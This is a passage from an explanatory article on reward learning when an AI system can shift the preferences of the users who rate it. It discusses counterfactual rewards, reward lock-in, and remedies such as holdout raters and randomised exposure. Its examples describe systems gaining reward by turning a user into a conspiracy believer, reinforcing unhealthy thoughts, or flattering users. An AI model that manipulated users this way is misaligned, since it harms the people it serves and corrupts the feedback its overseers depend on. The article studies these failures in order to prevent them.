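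Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on what people would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. In the grid, the default was to go to the mother, so the correct goal was whatever she would say. When the parents' answers were independent, an ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 points but earned only 2.45 when the mother's answer defined the goal. The counterfactual agent asked the mother and earned 5.0. The method works in a grid where the agent can calculate the counterfactual, but with people, developers would have to estimate it. Letting people revise the goal while the agent is running will also almost certainly make the learning process riggable.

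### Which preferences should count?

A counterfactual can remove the policy's influence, but that is not always desirable, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and a chatbot may have helped. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives each person a state θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the world, and the same person may reward the same action differently in different states.

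In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob values each showing at −100 in his natural state and at 100 once he believes. If the system maximises the reward that Bob gives at each moment, showing him theories ten times earns −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, although the same ten actions are worth −1,000 by his original preferences. For any horizon longer than two steps, the system earns the most reward by turning Bob into a believer.

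Fixing the reward at his initial preferences would prevent this if he started in his natural state, but if he were already a believer, the system would keep him one. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Their other example is a therapy chatbot that reinforces unhealthy thoughts because its user endorsed them when the developers fitted the reward model. Freezing a reward model therefore protects people's early preferences from the policy's influence, including preferences that were mistaken.

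Each of the eight objectives they compared either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious, sometimes to the point that doing nothing was the only acceptable behaviour. Even perfect measurements of both of Bob's reward functions would not settle which one the system should serve. The influence can look desirable if the story changes but the numbers stay the same, for example if Bob were learning to enjoy something worthwhile.

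### Remedies that still work

**Holdout raters** judge responses but don't use the policy themselves. Their standards can't shift through use of the policy, and it can't learn their individual weaknesses, so they protect against gradual changes in preference and against the targeting in Williams and colleagues' experiments. But they can misunderstand what the original user wanted, and a fabricated quotation may fool them as easily as anyone else, so they need sources, tools and enough time to check an answer. Some of them should also review conversations from small groups of users separately, since a random sample would include few of the susceptible 2%.

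**Delayed judgement** works best when time reveals a fact. A traveller who wrongly believes that a booking succeeded may rate the chatbot highly today and very poorly at the airport. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could discourage flattery that users later regret, but it could also make matters worse if the policy changes what users value. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob gives his highest ratings after he has become a believer, so a longer horizon makes influencing him worthwhile.

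Waiting doesn't reliably remove influence either. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues had a chatbot present social media favourably while users discussed it. The effect on their attitudes was 0.17 standard deviations at first and still 0.10 three weeks later. Correcting the claims may work better than waiting, since Costello and colleagues found that later conversations correcting the conspiracy claims reversed the change in belief. Developers could therefore show raters the strongest evidence against a response before asking for a final judgement.

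**Randomised exposure** measures how much the policy has changed the users who rate its responses. Developers randomly assign users to the new policy or an older one for several weeks, then ask both groups to rate the same set of responses. If the first group gives flattering responses an average of 4.3 and the second gives them 4.0, exposure to the new policy has raised the average rating of those responses by 0.3. Both groups need to rate the same set because, if each rated only its own chatbot's responses, the difference would mix changes in the responses with changes in the users. For the same reason, random assignment to a policy is not a valid instrument for the quality of its responses once the policy also affects the users who rate them.

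Such tests need many people. Velez and colleagues estimated the covert effect at 1 point, with a standard error of 1.36 points, from 2,566 respondents. A similar experiment would need about 37,000 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. A company with millions of users could run one, but the average could hide a large effect on a few users, so the company would also have to examine vulnerable groups separately.

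The group with the older policy lets developers estimate what people would have said without the new policy, which is the counterfactual in Armstrong and colleagues' remedy. Training on that group's judgements would stop the new policy from gaining reward by changing its own users, but it would also discard anything useful those users had learned. If the new chatbot had taught people to spot weak arguments, its users might rate persuasive nonsense lower than the comparison group did, and developers would have good reason to prefer its users' ratings.
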